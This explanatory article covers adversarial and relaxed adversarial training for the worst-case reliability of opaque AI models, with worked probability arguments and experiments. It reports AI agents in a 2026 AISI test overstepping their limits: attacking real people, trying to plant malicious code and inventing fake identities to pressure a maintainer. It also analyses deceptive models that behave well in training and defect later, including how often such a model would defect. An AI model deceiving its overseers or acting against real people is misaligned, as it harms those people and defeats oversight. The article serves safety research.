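# Adversarial training and relaxed adversarial training for the worst-case reliability of opaque learned models

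## The problem of rare failures in models that cannot be read

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs where it fails. An adversary, which may be a person or another program, searches for these inputs. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary may also describe an input that nobody can yet produce. Between 2016 and 2020, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and other researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) worked out how these methods might stop a powerful AI system from failing catastrophically on some rare input. Their work also included formal verification and tools for looking inside a model. They wanted methods that would work even if nobody understood how the system reached its decisions.

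### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. To train one, developers run it on examples from a training distribution (the pool of situations they can sample), score each output with a loss function, and use gradient descent to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. After enough steps, the network does well on typical examples, but it follows a procedure that nobody wrote and that nobody can work out by reading the weights. Such a network is called an opaque model.

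Gradient descent lowers the expected loss over inputs drawn from the training distribution. Worst-case reliability depends on the maximum loss over every input that may arise, which can be far higher. If a failure incurs a thousand times the loss of an ordinary mistake, but its trigger appears only once in a hundred million inputs, it adds a hundred-thousandth as much to the average loss as an ordinary mistake on every input would. It therefore has little effect on the weights, and none if the trigger never appears in training.

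A model that behaved well throughout a long training run may still have a substantial chance of failing in deployment. Hubinger worked out a simple case in his post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). A model behaves well at each of n training steps and then runs for m steps in deployment. All steps are independent draws from one distribution, and before training, every probability of good behaviour per step from 0 to 1 is assumed equally likely. The probability of at least one bad step in deployment is then m / (m + n + 1). A system that runs for as long as it trained therefore has about an even chance of misbehaving at least once, and reducing the risk to one per cent takes roughly ninety-nine training steps for every deployment step. The risk is lower if a disaster takes several bad steps. Hubinger estimated that a risk of ε falls to about ε² when it takes two. But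 Christiano had defined a catastrophe in 2016 as an event that people are unwilling to let happen even once.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. In a February 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger pointed out that the world drifts away from the training data in ways as simple as the date changing. Continued training after release does not remove the problem, because the model still has to act on each new input before anyone can correct it, and correction cannot undo permanent damage. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), who tested adversarial training on a language model, treated good average performance as the aim where no single action is catastrophic, and avoiding the worst case as important where one could be.

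*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argued against counting on greater capability to bring worst-case reliability, because superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero remained highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. That evidence concerns narrow systems and inputs that an attacker constructs on purpose, but it is still a fair warning that a system can perform very well on average and fail badly in the worst case.

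### Prosaic alignment and its likeliest obstacle

In November 2016 Christiano described "prosaic" artificial general intelligence, a system that can replicate human behaviour but is built by scaling up known learning methods, without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would understand it about as poorly as they understand present networks. He put the chance of this at more than ten per cent, and argued that researchers could start work on aligning such a system at once because most of the unknown engineering details hardly affect the problem. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the problem was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that no argument for infeasibility came near the rigour it would need, and that a convincing one would be valuable because people would then know they had to rely on coordination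 to prevent a catastrophe.

His own main doubt was about rare failures. In February 2018 he called the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that prosaic alignment might be impossible, if the empirical facts were also unfavourable. A powerful system that fails badly may quickly do irreversible damage, so a low failure rate does not make it safe.

### Malign and benign failures

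Christiano did not hope to remove every failure. He called a failure benign when a system performs poorly because it cannot handle a novel situation, as when a self-driving car meets a flooded road and brakes erratically. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. For example, a program that manages a company's servers might receive an input showing that the monitoring is down, and then copy itself to machines outside the company's control.

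Benign failures can still kill people. They may create vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit, and in a high-stakes setting they may pose an existential risk, as human incompetence can. But Christiano thought that eliminating them in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He worried more about malign failures because they systematically favour the system's goals over human values, which makes them dangerous even when there is no other hazard. He also thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable on every input.

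The line between the two can blur. Christiano's example is a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. The search applies the system's full intelligence to the predicted preferences, so it tends to find strategies that the prediction overrates. A small error that looks benign can therefore lead the system to work against the person. Christiano hoped to sharpen the distinction by aiming for corrigible behaviour, roughly that of a system that helps people correct it, rather than optimal behaviour, but he called that hope highly speculative.

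### Acceptable behaviour

An adversary searching for failures needs a definition of failure. Falling short of the best answer is too strict a definition to be useful, because every model does so on some inputs. Christiano instead requires only acceptable behaviour, and Hubinger quotes his two conditions for this standard in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The first is that developers can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour on every input must not make a hard problem much harder.

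The conditions are hard to satisfy together. A model could easily meet a requirement such as "never prints a threat" on every input and still do great harm. "Never gives a wrong answer" would rule out the harm, but no model could meet it. Hubinger's intermediate candidates include corrigibility, not deceiving the overseer (the person or system that judges the model's behaviour), and myopia, which means roughly that the model does not optimise for anything beyond its immediate task. A model could meet these requirements even if it made honest mistakes or did nothing.

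A model that never acts is useless but acceptable on every input, so acceptability by itself takes no skill. By contrast, labelling photographs correctly under every tiny alteration requires a network to get an intricate boundary right everywhere. Christiano guessed that this needs a larger network than labelling most altered photographs correctly does. A property such as "takes no action well chosen to break the training process" does not need such precision. Very many models have it, and a model can keep a wide margin by declining any action that comes close to violating it. Training then amounts to searching that large set for a skilled model, and the property need not be hard to satisfy even when the task is hard.

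In an online debate with Christiano, a critic argued that avoiding catastrophe cannot be treated as an easy side condition once people use AI for something big. If a project consists of thousands of small decisions, a vote among several copies of a model can correct independent errors, but not errors that all lean the same way. Decisions that each look harmless may then add up to a catastrophe, so on this view avoiding catastrophe is part of all the system's reasoning. Christiano granted that his approach does not handle such cases in full generality, and said that he was addressing a narrower class of failures, those he regarded as failures of alignment. The reply seems reasonable, but it makes the guarantee narrower than the phrase "never fails catastrophically" suggests.

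The judge has to consider both what the model did and what happened afterwards. In a world that can produce any observations at all, some sequences of events look catastrophic whatever the model does, so no model could pass a test based on outcomes alone. Under Christiano's 2016 formulation, a model therefore fails only if it makes a catastrophically bad decision on observations it could fairly be expected to handle.

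### Amplification, inner alignment and deceptive models

Christiano expected his techniques to work much better with an overseer significantly smarter than the model being trained, and he proposed amplification as a way to get one. A person with a question too hard to settle alone, such as whether a long plan hides a danger, splits it into smaller questions, gives each to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. The team is slower than one copy but, if all goes well, more capable. Developers can use its judgements to train the next model, and then repeat the process. The obvious worry is circularity, because the overseer consists largely of the model it judges. An overseer that does well on average might miss a flaw in the current model. Christiano therefore proposed making "try to verify that the current agent is benign" about half of all the training tasks, so that an overseer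 that failed on the current model would also do poorly on average. He accepted that the approach fails if models cannot learn to do this checking well.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers models that search through possible plans for those that score well on some internal objective. Inner alignment is the problem of getting this internal objective to match the loss function, while outer alignment is the problem of getting the loss function to match what the programmers want. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both versions behave identically in training, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the red-seeker will navigate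 expertly to the wrong place, which is a simple example of a malign failure. Hubinger said on AXRP that which goal the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the training process, meaning its tendency to favour some internal solutions over others that perform equally well.

A deceptive model behaves well in training to pursue another goal later. Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for deception: the model has an objective that extends across updates to its weights, it has some idea of the objective that training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. They illustrated the incentive with an agent on a small grid, where the training objective is to reach corner A and the agent's own objective is to reach corner B. The agent runs five times, and the developers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, the update makes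 it seek A instead, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it avoids modification and can reach B on the remaining three. They assumed that the agent knows the whole schedule, and they presented deception as a hypothetical phenomenon.

If it is real, though, it undermines the natural remedy of training on ever more varied mazes. That training may eliminate models that simply seek red and leave one that has worked out what the training rewards without adopting it as a goal. The inputs that would expose such a model are what a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "dangerous inputs", meaning contexts in which successful rogue behaviour is a genuine option, and developers can hardly create a real one for training.

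### Levels of access to a model

How well any method works on such a model depends on what access its users have to the model. With query access, users can only choose inputs and see outputs, as a member of the public does when typing questions into a chatbot. With weight access, they can read, differentiate through and alter the model's numbers without knowing what the numbers mean. For example, an engineer can calculate which tiny change to each pixel of a photograph would most increase the network's error, or add a number to an internal layer and see how the output changes.

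Interpretive access is the ability to say what a model's internal numbers mean, for instance that a certain pattern of activity represents the model's estimate that someone is testing it. Developers normally have weight access to their own models, but a model is opaque if even they lack interpretive access to it. Transparency tools are attempts to supply that access. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues judged that existing transparency methods were too limited for developers to select models by examining their internal workings in detail.

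### The proposals in order

- **May 2016:** Christiano described learning with catastrophes, a set-up in which a judge marks catastrophic behaviour during training and an adversary plays the part of the environment to provoke it.
- **February 2018:** Christiano presented adversarial training, verification and transparency as complementary routes to worst-case reliability, with amplification in support.
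- **June 2019:** Hubinger and colleagues set out the inner alignment problem and deceptive alignment, and discussed adversarial training as a partial remedy.
- **September 2019:** Hubinger formalised Christiano's proposal to let the adversary offer descriptions, called pseudo-inputs, and shifted much of the burden to an overseer with transparency tools. The post's source files are in evhub's repository *relaxed-adversarial-training* (2019), which dates from 10 September.
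- **2020:** Hubinger compared complete schemes for training advanced AI, some of which joined amplification to relaxed adversarial training or to intermittent checks by an overseer.

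## From random testing to an adversary's search

Random testing needs only query access. Developers run the model on a sample of inputs, check every output, and treat a clean record as evidence of reliability. Hubinger's formula, m / (m + n + 1), measures the strength of that evidence when n clean test steps precede m deployment steps.

### What a clean test record proves

The formula follows from an argument about rankings. Let p be the model's unknown probability of behaving acceptably at each step. Before the test, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so p is like a point dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each step is like dropping another point on the same line. The model behaves acceptably if the new point lands below p, which happens with probability p, and fails if it lands above p.

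The n test points, the m deployment points, and p make m + n + 1 points in total, each equally likely to be the highest. If the test is clean, p lies above all n test points, so a failure occurs in deployment exactly when the highest of all the points is a deployment point. The chance of that is m / (m + n + 1), and knowing how p ranks against the test points does not change it.

A model that has run for n = 1,000,000 steps without failing has about a 0.1 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next m = 1,000 steps, and about a 99.9 per cent chance over the next m = 1,000,000,000. Its record is consistent with a failure rate of around one in a million, which would rarely cause a failure in a thousand steps but would cause about a thousand failures in a billion.

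Hubinger regards the assumption about p as conservative because, under it, a model that fails half the time is no less likely than one that almost never fails. The assumption also assigns zero probability to a model that never fails, so for any fixed test the chance of failure approaches certainty as m grows. Someone who thinks a perfect model is fairly likely will calculate a lower chance of failure, but that belief needs a justification other than the test.

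The risk is smaller if a disaster requires several failures. At least d failures occur in deployment exactly when the d highest points are all deployment points. The chance of that is m / (m + n + 1) times (m − 1) / (m + n), and so on for d factors, which is close to the d-th power of the chance of a single failure when m is much larger than d. With a million test steps, a thousand deployment steps and d = 2, the risk drops from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Hubinger reached the same approximate rule by numerical optimisation. He also found that, when the risk is small, it falls by a further factor of about m^(d−1) if the failures must be consecutive. Over a billion deployment steps, requiring two failures instead of one only reduces the risk from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent.

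Hubinger also considered a deceptive model that cannot tell training from deployment, and so can only misbehave at random. Suppose that developers discard the model if it misbehaves once in training, and that its only goal is to misbehave at least once in deployment. If it behaves well on each step with probability p, its chance of success over n training steps and m deployment steps is p^n × (1 − p^m). This is highest when p^m = n / (m + n). A model that passes training therefore misbehaves in deployment with probability m / (m + n), which is almost exactly the figure for accidental failures. With a million training steps and a billion deployment steps, the model does best by misbehaving about seven times per billion steps. It passes training 99.3 per cent of the time, and then misbehaves at least once in deployment with probability 99.9 per cent.

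That result does not hold if the model can tell training from deployment, because the model can then behave perfectly throughout the test, however large n is. Hubinger added that some inputs may matter more to the model than others, and that if it defects only on the inputs where defection does the most damage, the harm will be worse than the formula predicts.

### Sampling at the scale of deployment

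The gap between n and m is large in practice. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that safety evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. To get more information from each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to it, instead of recording whether one answer was harmful. That probability is often small but not zero.

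The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability q into a score, −log(−log q). They fit a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extend the line to rarer queries. From 900 queries about making dangerous substances, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

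This improves on counting failures, but it still assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also fits a line to only ten points, and the result can change with the test set. A failure that depends on a trigger absent from the sample would produce no rising trend to extrapolate.

Real conversations bring a test closer to the deployment distribution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. On the categories they could compare, when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, against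 54 per cent for OpenAI's collection of prompts that had made earlier models fail.

In one case, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a behaviour they call calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. So even though the test used real user messages, its steps were not draws from the deployment distribution. For new kinds of misbehaviour, they set the detection threshold at about 0.003 per cent. A behaviour just below that threshold could still appear about 30,000 times in a billion replies. They recommend their method for estimating how often a model misbehaves, but still consider deliberate stress tests crucial for rare and severe failures.

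### Ten bad runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents to solve a cyber-security challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations over the open internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

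A smaller test could easily have missed all of this. If AISI had picked eight of the 122 runs at random, it would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 20 runs, the chance would still have been 15 per cent. Under Hubinger's formula, the chance of at least one bad run in the next 112 after ten clean ones is 112 / 123, or 91 per cent. A problem would have been even easier to miss with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved in one of its 35 runs. A random sample of ten of those runs would have missed it 71 per cent of the time.

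The runs behind these figures were not interchangeable. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Ten in 122 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. Staff reviewed the runs only after AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from; the evaluation itself had not revealed the problem. A test also needs someone or something to judge the behaviour it produces.

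How often the failure appeared depended heavily on where the test started. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of these replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned action of any kind in nine of its 43 runs. Testers who start from a dangerous situation can see a failure many times in few runs, but Anthropic knew where to start only because the failure had already happened, and an adversary has to find such situations beforehand.

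### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano described a form of training that does not require test inputs to resemble deployment inputs. An agent A works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything A observed and did. During training, a judge (Christiano calls it the oracle) can decide whether any given transcript is catastrophic. His example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

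The judge can rule on invented transcripts as well as real ones, so A can start learning to avoid catastrophes before it acts in the world. Once a real episode begins, A cannot consult the judge, because nobody has time to review each action before A takes it. If one catastrophe occurs in a real episode, the whole procedure counts as having failed. Christiano therefore scores a training procedure by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. He asks A to do as well as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision.

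To get around the ban on consulting the judge, one reader of the proposal suggested training a second model to predict the judge's verdicts. A could check its plans against those predictions while acting, and would prefer plans that still pass after small changes. This might well catch some failures, but the predictor would be another learned model with rare failures of its own.

If calls to the judge cost nothing, Christiano's problem has a simple solution. Before each real episode, the developers "harden" the agent with a loop:

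1. Run A in every possible environment and have the judge examine each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to the first step.

When a full pass finds no catastrophe, A moves on to the real episode. If A does not act at random, a catastrophe cannot follow, because the real environment is one that A has just faced. This guarantee does not depend on how common an environment is, so it covers even a situation that arises once in a hundred million episodes.

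The loop must also end if A is a competent learner. Every catastrophe the loop finds gives A an example on which A did much worse than a catastrophe-free policy would have. A competent learner makes only a limited number of such mistakes before learning a policy that avoids them. The number of passes is therefore at most the time A needs to learn that policy, plus one clean pass for each episode.

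The number of possible environments makes the loop impractical. Suppose A can receive any of ten observations at each step and an episode lasts 20 steps. There are then 10^20 possible sequences of observations. Checking all of them at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years, and one extra step would multiply that by ten. If the observations are camera images, there are far more sequences, because an image can take far more than ten values.

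### Whether any policy is always safe

The loop ends only if some policy is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. If no such policy exists, every pass finds another catastrophe, because A cannot learn to avoid them all. Whether one exists depends mostly on how the judge decides what counts as catastrophic. No policy would qualify if the judge considered only outcomes, so Christiano's judge looks for a bad decision on observations that A could fairly be expected to handle.

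It is hard to say exactly what such a judge should blame A for, because the judge has to decide how much foresight to demand. For example, a self-driving car may be travelling at the legal speed when a child runs out from behind a van, too close for the car to stop. The car made no bad decision in that last second, but a more cautious car might have slowed down on seeing the van, and a still more cautious one might have avoided the street.

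A reader of Christiano's proposal argued that the goal changes if the judge blames A only for disasters that A could have foreseen. Training then makes the agent robustly corrigible but does not ensure that no catastrophe ever happens. Another reader replied that preventing every catastrophe would be a bad goal anyway, because the agent would spend much of its effort predicting and warding off disasters instead of doing its task. The first reader accepted that agents need some leeway, but still wanted the proposal to state that it requires a judge that can assign responsibility. That seems right, because the assumption that a safe policy exists becomes plausible only once the judge can do this.

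Doing nothing is the obvious candidate for a safe policy, and it probably works for a system that only gives advice. But doing nothing can be catastrophic when a system already controls something, such as the steering of a car at speed. The assumption that a safe policy exists is therefore stronger for systems that run cars or power stations than for systems that answer questions.

One objection in the same discussion was that training may not need to target catastrophes, since even a weak agent would know enough to avoid them if it were corrigible. The reply was that an agent may look corrigible on its training inputs but behave malignly after release, so searching for catastrophic failures is part of making it corrigible.

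### The game between agent and adversary

Christiano's practical version replaces the search over all environments with a second learner, the adversary B. The two play a game in which A acts as it would in the world, and B supplies everything that A observes. B wins if the judge marks the resulting transcript as catastrophic, and otherwise A wins. Before each real episode, training goes as follows:

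1. Set a counter to zero.
2. A and B take turns, A choosing actions and B choosing observations, until they have produced a complete transcript.
3. If the transcript is catastrophic, A trains on it with a reward of −1 and B with a reward of +1. The counter goes back to zero.
4. If the transcript is not catastrophic, B trains on it with a reward of −1, and the counter goes up by one.
5. Once the counter reaches a limit N, which the developers choose, A moves on to the real episode. Otherwise A and B play again.

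B improves during the game because it learns which situations cause A to make mistakes. In the car example, B might first try ordinary traffic, then faded road markings, and then faded markings next to a misleading speed sign. A learns from each mistake B finds, so B has to look for new ones.

N clean tests on random inputs support a conclusion about deployment only if deployment resembles the tests, while N clean games support one only if B is at least as good at producing catastrophes as the real world is. Christiano presented this second condition as a hope rather than a result, since nothing in the game measures how good B is. A long run of clean games could mean that A is safe, or that B has stopped improving.

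B needs only query access to A, and the developers change A's weights only through ordinary training. The game also assumes a judge that people can trust, which is harder to provide. Christiano thought that a person could judge weak systems, but that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. He wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that was more competent than A and could find out what A knew about its own actions.

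A trusted judge must also decide how to assess a model that thinks the situation is fake. B invents the model's observations, and a capable model may notice. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this problem in simulated copies of AISI's test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A judge that excused every such failure would discard many of the adversary's most useful finds.

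Training against catastrophes also has to take place where a catastrophe does no harm. *Online Learning 2*, a formal treatment of learning with catastrophes, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid them, but describes those conditions as very tricky to meet. One is a strict separation between training, where failures are allowed, and real use, where they are not. This separation fails if the system can escape its training simulation. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need to escape. After the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected. *Online Learning 2* also requires knowledge of the input distribution and a partly correct hypothesis about where catastrophes lie, and developers who worry about unforeseen failures are unlikely to have either.

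Christiano discussed the game further in a post on red teams, which are groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. He saw serious problems with the approach and did not think it could work alone, but he thought it could be useful alongside other techniques.

### Failures the adversary misses

In 2018 Christiano illustrated the basic problem with a simple model in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. Doubling the search time then turns up only one more failure, and searching a million times longer turns up about 20 more. Because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, Christiano concluded that some kinds of failure would inevitably appear in deployment that the adversary had not found in training.

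The model treats failures as separate, which may be too pessimistic. If training on one failure teaches A to avoid a whole family of similar ones, the adversary does not have to find every member. Experiments are needed to determine how far this generalization extends. But a longer search does not help with some failures, because the adversary cannot construct the input that triggers them. For example, the input might have to contain the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem.

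Christiano listed six ways to make the adversary's job easier:

- Use transparency tools to point the adversary towards likely failures.
- Use the same tools to count a success whenever the model reasons in a way that could lead to catastrophe in other situations.
- Combine the search with verification, meaning mathematical proof about a model's behaviour, to guide the adversary and widen the attacks it may use.
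- Let the adversary control part of the model's internal computation, within limits that stop it from causing failures trivially.
- Change the model's inputs so that the adversary can fake them more easily.
- Use amplification to make the adversary more capable without changing its task.

Of these approaches, changing the inputs and amplifying the adversary need only query access. An adversary that controls internal computation needs weight access, as does most verification of neural networks. The two uses of transparency tools need interpretive access. Christiano also expected practical trouble with the training, which might take very long to settle or never settle, but he thought this less likely to be fatal than missed failures.

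Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might find every important failure, but he doubted that anyone could know it had. The adversary has to find every way the agent could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. Christiano wanted a strong argument that a system would perform well in the worst case, and Shah saw no reason to expect adversarial training to provide one.

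The objection is hard to answer with the game alone. Hardening by exhaustive search ends with a proof because it tries every environment, whereas the game ends after the adversary fails N times, leaving an unknown share of environments untried. Raising N or training B for longer makes an undiscovered failure less likely but doesn't bound its probability. Shah still supported the research because removing some failures is worthwhile even if nobody can show that none remain.

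## Experiments with adversaries that produce real inputs

For Christiano's scheme to work, the adversary has to find failures that random testing would miss, and training on those failures has to make the model safer on inputs the adversary never tried. Experiments can measure both. Since 2018, researchers have shown that an adversary can find failures far faster than random testing. They have had much less success making models safer on untried inputs, and in some cases they could not tell whether training had removed a failure or only made it harder to find.

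### Searching with the help of weaker agents

A reliable agent is hard to attack because it fails so rarely that an adversary has few examples to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind encountered this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), where they trained a simulated human body to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 30,000 random episodes would have had a 76 per cent chance of showing no falls.

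An agent falls often early in training, and the developers already have a record of where each episode started and how it ended. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict, from the starting position and the stage of training, how likely the agent was to fall. To attack the final agent, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until it fell.

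They explained the gain with a simplified case, in which the chance of failure is the difficulty of the starting position multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If an early agent fails a thousand times as often as the final one, its records contain a thousand times as many examples of difficult positions. The network's estimate of the final agent's weakness may still be wrong, but this does no harm, because the search depends only on which positions are riskier than others.

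In the median case, the guided search found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Across the five agents tested in each setting, the number of episodes fell by a median factor of 3,100 for the body and 198 for the car. The time needed fell by less, by a factor of about 61 for the body and 27 for the car, because the network had to be trained first.

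A cruder adversary reran the agent from starting positions where it had failed in training. This often beat random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five bodies. That agent had learned to handle those positions but could still fall from others.

To estimate how often an agent fails, rather than just find a failure, Uesato and colleagues tested positions predicted to be risky more often than they occur in normal use, then corrected for the imbalance. If a position comes up fifty times as often in the test as in normal use, each failure from it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The corrected estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor, as long as every position that can produce a failure has some chance of being chosen.

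Poor predictions make the estimate noisier. Uesato and colleagues proved that the noise is lowest when the tester samples each position in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability. Suppose one position in a hundred is hard and leads to a fall 1 per cent of the time, while the rest lead to a fall once in a million. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.001, so the tester should use hard positions in about half the episodes. A fall then occurs about once in 200 episodes instead of once in 9,900. Using only hard positions would produce falls faster, but would not measure the failure rate in the other 99 per cent.

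With this method, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the body's failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For the car, this method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

The method needs only query access to the final agent and the records from its training. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that it is insufficient unless the final agent fails in much the same way as its predecessors. That assumption is reasonable for failures such as falling over, but much less so for deception, since an early version that had not yet learned to deceive would leave no record of the situations in which a later one would defect. If the network badly underestimates the risk of failure from some positions, a test of ordinary length will usually miss them and make the agent look safer than it is.

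Uesato and colleagues used their guided method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the agent saved during training, but they did not train the agent on the failures they found. Random testing had found no failure in 36 of the versions by the end of the evaluation, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen by the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

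### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, continued a project that Christiano proposed. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues built a system designed to continue stories without injuring any characters. A language model called the generator reads three sentences and proposes a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries another.

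An injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe. Injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a failure that people without special training could recognise. No program could label the examples correctly, so they paid contractors to do it.

The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled passages, a tenth of which contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each:

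1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand and submitted those that the classifier scored below 5 per cent. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased the successful attacks. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious passages with the help of a software tool. This added 4,904.

The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. It could rank the replacements with only query access, by trying each one and reading the new score. Highlighting required access to the weights, because the tool calculated each word's influence by differentiating through the classifier, which can be done without understanding what the classifier's weights or activations mean.

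Contractors then attacked the first and last classifiers without knowing which was which. The average time they needed to get an injury past the classifier rose from 13 minutes for the first to 26 minutes for the last with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The later classifiers caught most of the attacks written against earlier ones. Attacks written against the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had missed its remaining weaknesses rather than created them.

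Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. Ziegler and colleagues had more than 100,000 fresh passages labelled, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Three of the four classifiers each missed two of these, and the other missed three. When the first classifier filtered the generator's output, an estimated 0.003 per cent of the accepted sentences contained an injury, compared with about 0.002 per cent for the last classifier. The margins of error on these figures overlap almost completely.

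Most of the system's reliability came from a very strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any sentence they gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing an injury. About 2.4 per cent of the unfiltered sentences contained an injury, and the first classifier cut that rate roughly 800-fold before any adversarial training. The threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, but raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. A story has many possible harmless continuations, and Ziegler and colleagues did not settle whether such a strict filter would reduce quality as little on other tasks.

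At a failure rate of 0.003 per cent, a person checking random output would have to read about 33,000 accepted sentences to find one that described an injury, but a contractor using the tool could get one past the same classifier in 13 minutes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because contractors could write sentences that the generator would be very unlikely to produce. By contrast, Uesato and colleagues searched only starting positions that could arise in normal use.

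### How much a doubling is worth

The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury. In September 2022 Ziegler, who posts under the name dmz, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen well short of this aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. Training had neither lowered the failure rate on random samples nor removed the worst failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher had found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the final classifier put the chance that it contained an injury at 0.1 per cent.

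The team attributed part of the problem to its instructions, which told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. Contractors responded by writing borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died earlier, so the classifier was trained on few of the blatant injuries that it could still miss. The team also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool. Many contractors kept using one trick that worked, so the examples were less varied than their number suggests.

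Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to detect signs that a contractor had rewritten the text. A classifier that flagged odd phrasing would be harder for the same contractors to fool, but no better at recognizing injuries. This would explain why the attacks took longer while performance on ordinary text stayed the same, but the team did not test it directly.

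A critic of the project had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure, but the team had only doubled the time needed to find one. Several doublings might add up to a real safety guarantee, but he expected the first to be the easiest. The team replied that about 4,900 tool-assisted examples were very few for a model of that size, and that larger models should learn more from each one.

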